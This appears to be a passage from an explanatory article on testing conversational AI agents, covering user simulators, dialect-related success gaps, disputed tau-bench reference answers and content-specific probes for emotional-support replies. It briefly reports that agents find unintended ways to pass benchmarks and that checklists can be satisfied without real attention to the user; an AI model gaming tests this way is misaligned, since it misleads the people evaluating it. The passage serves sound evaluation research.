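The choice of simulator also affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same GPT-4o agent solved 67.0% of retail tasks with one Claude model as the customer and 75.9% with a newer one. With American participants as customers, it succeeded 45.2% of the time on a smaller set of tasks chosen to span all levels of difficulty. On tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of people. On tasks it had failed in all five, it succeeded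 with 30.8%, though part of that rise from zero may be chance, since tasks selected for five straight failures will usually show a higher success rate when tried again.

The success rate also varied with the customer's dialect: it was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A test with only one simulated customer would not have shown this gap.

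Testers can check a user simulator the same way they check an agent, by breaking it on purpose. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, dropping requirements or approving broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected only five or six of the ten. Their combined scores even favoured simulated users told to approve broken work.

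The new measures the same researchers propose detected all ten, but the standard was lenient because a drop in any one measure counted as detection. The measures that compare whole groups of users couldn't distinguish a normal group from one in which between a tenth and a half of the simulated users approved broken work. They also missed users who stopped too early, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real people and cutting them off made them look more realistic.

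For the booking test, a sensible compromise is to keep the messages that set or change the day fixed and use a model only to answer the agent's questions in between. Real people can take part in a smaller sample. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that this sample cover every domain and include easy and hard tasks, and that testers report whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

### When the reference answer may be wrong

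The people who played customers in that study often disagreed with the automatic score. They rated 70.6% of the runs with a reward of 0 as successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The researchers conclude that the reward does not capture what users care about.

The numbers don't show which side was right. People could see the agent's tool calls, so they had more evidence than an ordinary customer, but they couldn't see the reference answer. Some may have believed a false confirmation. In other cases, the reference answer may have been wrong, since this version of tau-bench has known errors. Cao and colleagues also found tasks that left out a legitimate solution, and tasks in which one part of the scoring accepted an alternative that another part penalised.

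The disagreements are a good place to look for mistakes on both sides. For each one, an expert can compare what the customer asked for, what the policy allowed and what the database recorded. Successful runs also need checking, because agents find ways to pass that the designers didn't intend. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks therefore need continual auditing and repair.

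### Conversations with no database

Even when the subject is a bereavement, a tester can design the conversation so that a good reply depends on something the user said earlier. Suppose a user writes that her brother has died and that they hadn't spoken for two years. Several messages later, she mentions that they made up by phone the week before he died. She then asks for help writing a few lines about the two of them to read at the funeral. "I'm so sorry for your loss" would be appropriate with or without the phone call. But if the assistant wrote lines regretting that they had never made peace, it would show that it had failed to take the call into account.

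The tester can use a pair of conversations here too, identical except that in the second the user says they never did make up. The tester then shows a judge both conversations and one draft, and asks which conversation the draft belongs to. If the draft would suit either, the judge can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time, however well the draft is written. The judge needs only the text provided and doesn't have to decide whether the assistant sounds understanding.

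The test is fair only if the last request calls for specific content, because a grieving person may just want a generic response. A high score would show that the draft depended on the phone call, not that it was kind or well judged.

The evidence that probes of this kind work is encouraging but indirect. *ENPMR-Bench* (2026) tests emotional-support agents that look up memories of the user. The models scored well on fluency and on sounding human, but replies based on unsuitable memories scored lower on empathy and coherence than replies based on the right one. The content-related scores therefore reflected a fault that fluency could have hidden. But an unsuitable memory can spoil a reply just by appearing in it, and an assistant that forgot everything and stayed vague might lose fewer points. In MultiChallenge, a model judge that used content-specific questions usually agreed with human raters,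 which is further evidence that such probes work.

A test needs more than a checklist if an assistant can complete the list without following what the user says. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as advisers on health, finance, travel and other subjects, with simulated users who had different needs. The health score measured how many of the expected questions the assistant asked the patient. MiniMax M3 had the highest health score, 62.3, but came last in customer service, with 22.7, and last on average across five domains. A doctor's standard questions suit almost any patient, so asking them is little evidence that the assistant followed the answers. By contrast, the benchmark counts a user's personal need only after the user has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond, as when a patient asks for an unfamiliar term in plainer words. Waiting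 a few turns before checking whether the assistant still avoids such terms would also test state tracking.
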